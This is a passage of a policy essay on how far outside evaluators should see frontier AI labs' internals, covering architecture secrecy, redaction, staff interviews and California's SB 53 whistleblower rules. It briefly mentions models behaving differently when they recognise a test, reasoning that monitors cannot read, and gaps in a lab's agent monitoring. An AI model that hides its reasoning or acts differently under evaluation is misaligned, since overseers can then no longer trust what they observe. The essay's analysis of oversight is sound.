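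Evaluators may be riskier than employees because they often work with several competing labs. They are also targets, as the theft of METR's access key in March showed. But employees also leave for rivals, often with large financial incentives to use what they know.

Finally, a complete ban makes sense only if narrower precautions would not work. A lab could tell two named evaluators instead of six, and bar them from working at a competitor for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed a similar restriction that would keep evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such precautions would not remove the risk, but labs already accept some risk when they tell their own engineers.

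People who argue for excluding architecture tend to overlook that it can include facts that matter directly to safety, such as whether a new design lets a model do more reasoning that nobody can read. If the lab alone decides what counts as architecture, it can withhold those facts without breaking its agreement. The argument therefore justifies keeping the full design from most evaluators, but not refusing every question about it.

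### Can outsiders judge safety without it?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It says that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. It adds that the European code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

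These are strong arguments for access to training records, internal tools and staff. Extending them to a model's architecture requires further assumptions. One is that some facts about safety depend on the architecture. This is plausible, since how much a model can work out without writing anything down probably depends on how its network processes information.

Evaluators may be able to learn such facts without seeing the design. They could give a model hard problems, forbid it to write out any steps and see how many it solves. If a new model solves far more of them than the old one, people reading its written reasoning may be missing more. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack came mainly from transcripts, and in the summer pilot, access to code and documents helped reveal a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. The published accounts don't suggest that either investigation required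 knowing the model's architecture.

Tests come after training, when the lab has already spent a great deal of money and would be reluctant to change the design. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An evaluator who knew the plan for a new design could ask for tests in advance and would know better where to look.

Outsiders shouldn't rely only on a lab's own description of its design, because the lab has an interest in making it sound safe. An evaluator could still check some of the lab's claims against test results. Outsiders can therefore judge many aspects of safety without seeing the architecture, but they may miss a danger that the design creates, and they will usually find dangers later than they would with access to the design.

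One compromise between the two arguments would be for an evaluator to ask whether a planned design increases unwritten reasoning, and by roughly how much, without asking how to build it. The answer might give a competitor a hint but would be far less useful than the design itself.

### Designs between secrecy and openness

Vetting evaluators is the simplest safeguard. METR (2026) describes monitoring its systems for signs of stolen accounts or unauthorised access to data, escalating unresolved alerts after 12 hours and testing its security at least once a year. Labs could require such measures from every evaluator. Labs also screen the individuals, but a lab that can reject evaluators for security reasons could use that power to keep out its critics. Transluce's agreement limits the screening to security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but this limit helps only if somebody can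 challenge a rejection.

On-site inspection keeps documents and devices inside the lab. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful but flatters Anthropic, because METR is there at the company's invitation and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

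That difference can affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood said they stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An inspector with a legal right to the records could have insisted on them from the start.

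Redaction rules work best if the lab and the evaluators agree on them before anyone knows what the evaluation will find. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a reasonable model in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Someone independent should also be able to read the full text and settle disputes. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving the decision to the team under review, though a regulator would be more independent still.

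Employee interviews are harder to protect. Apollo can speak only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a sensible guard against errors, but employees who worry about their jobs are unlikely to speak freely under these conditions. METR has proposed private interviews with staff instead. Clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors, which Korbak has requested, would also help. A lab could give staff an approved, encrypted channel that keeps records, and let them use it to share defined kinds of evidence without asking permission each time. The lab would then not need to search personal phones to find out what staff had told auditors.

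### What whistleblower law protects

An employee who believes her lab is hiding a danger may need a way to report it that the lab doesn't control. California's SB 53 protects some of these disclosures. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself.

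A covered employee may take the information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The lab cannot legally punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. The list does not include journalists, the public or independent evaluators.

| Hypothetical disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
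|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that her lab hid evidence that its model could help people build biological weapons | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |
| She tells her manager the same thing | Yes |
| She tells METR | No |
| She tells a newspaper or posts it online | No |
| A sales engineer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | No, though other laws may protect him |
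| The safety tester tells the attorney general that AI is generally advancing too fast | Probably not, because she has described no specific danger |

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap for the sales engineer, because it protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. But many dangerous things a lab might do are not illegal, and SB 53's threshold for those is high, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An employee who finds that a monitoring system misses half of what agents do may be unable to show that the flaw could lead to harm on that scale.

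SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. The channel is useful when middle managers are blocking a concern, but much less so when the directors already know about it and disagree.

It is unclear how the law would apply to the three researchers. Their jobs probably qualified, at least in part. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive could count as a disclosure to someone with authority over him, but a court would have to decide whether a warning about future designs described a specific enough danger. SB 53 would not protect his conversations with Greenblatt, or Korbak's with METR, even if neither man revealed a secret.

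If one of the researchers could prove that a protected disclosure had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That test suits disputes in which a company may have had both proper and improper motives. OpenAI would also have to give a court the explanation that the researchers say they never received in writing.

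The law lists few protected recipients, but the attorney general is a promising one. In November, California sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The claims are unproven, but the lawsuit shows that the office is willing to act on this kind of information. An employee who sends it evidence has more legal protection than one who sends the same file to METR, even though METR may be better able to understand it. Lawmakers could extend the same protection to employees who send evidence to vetted evaluators, on condition that the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.
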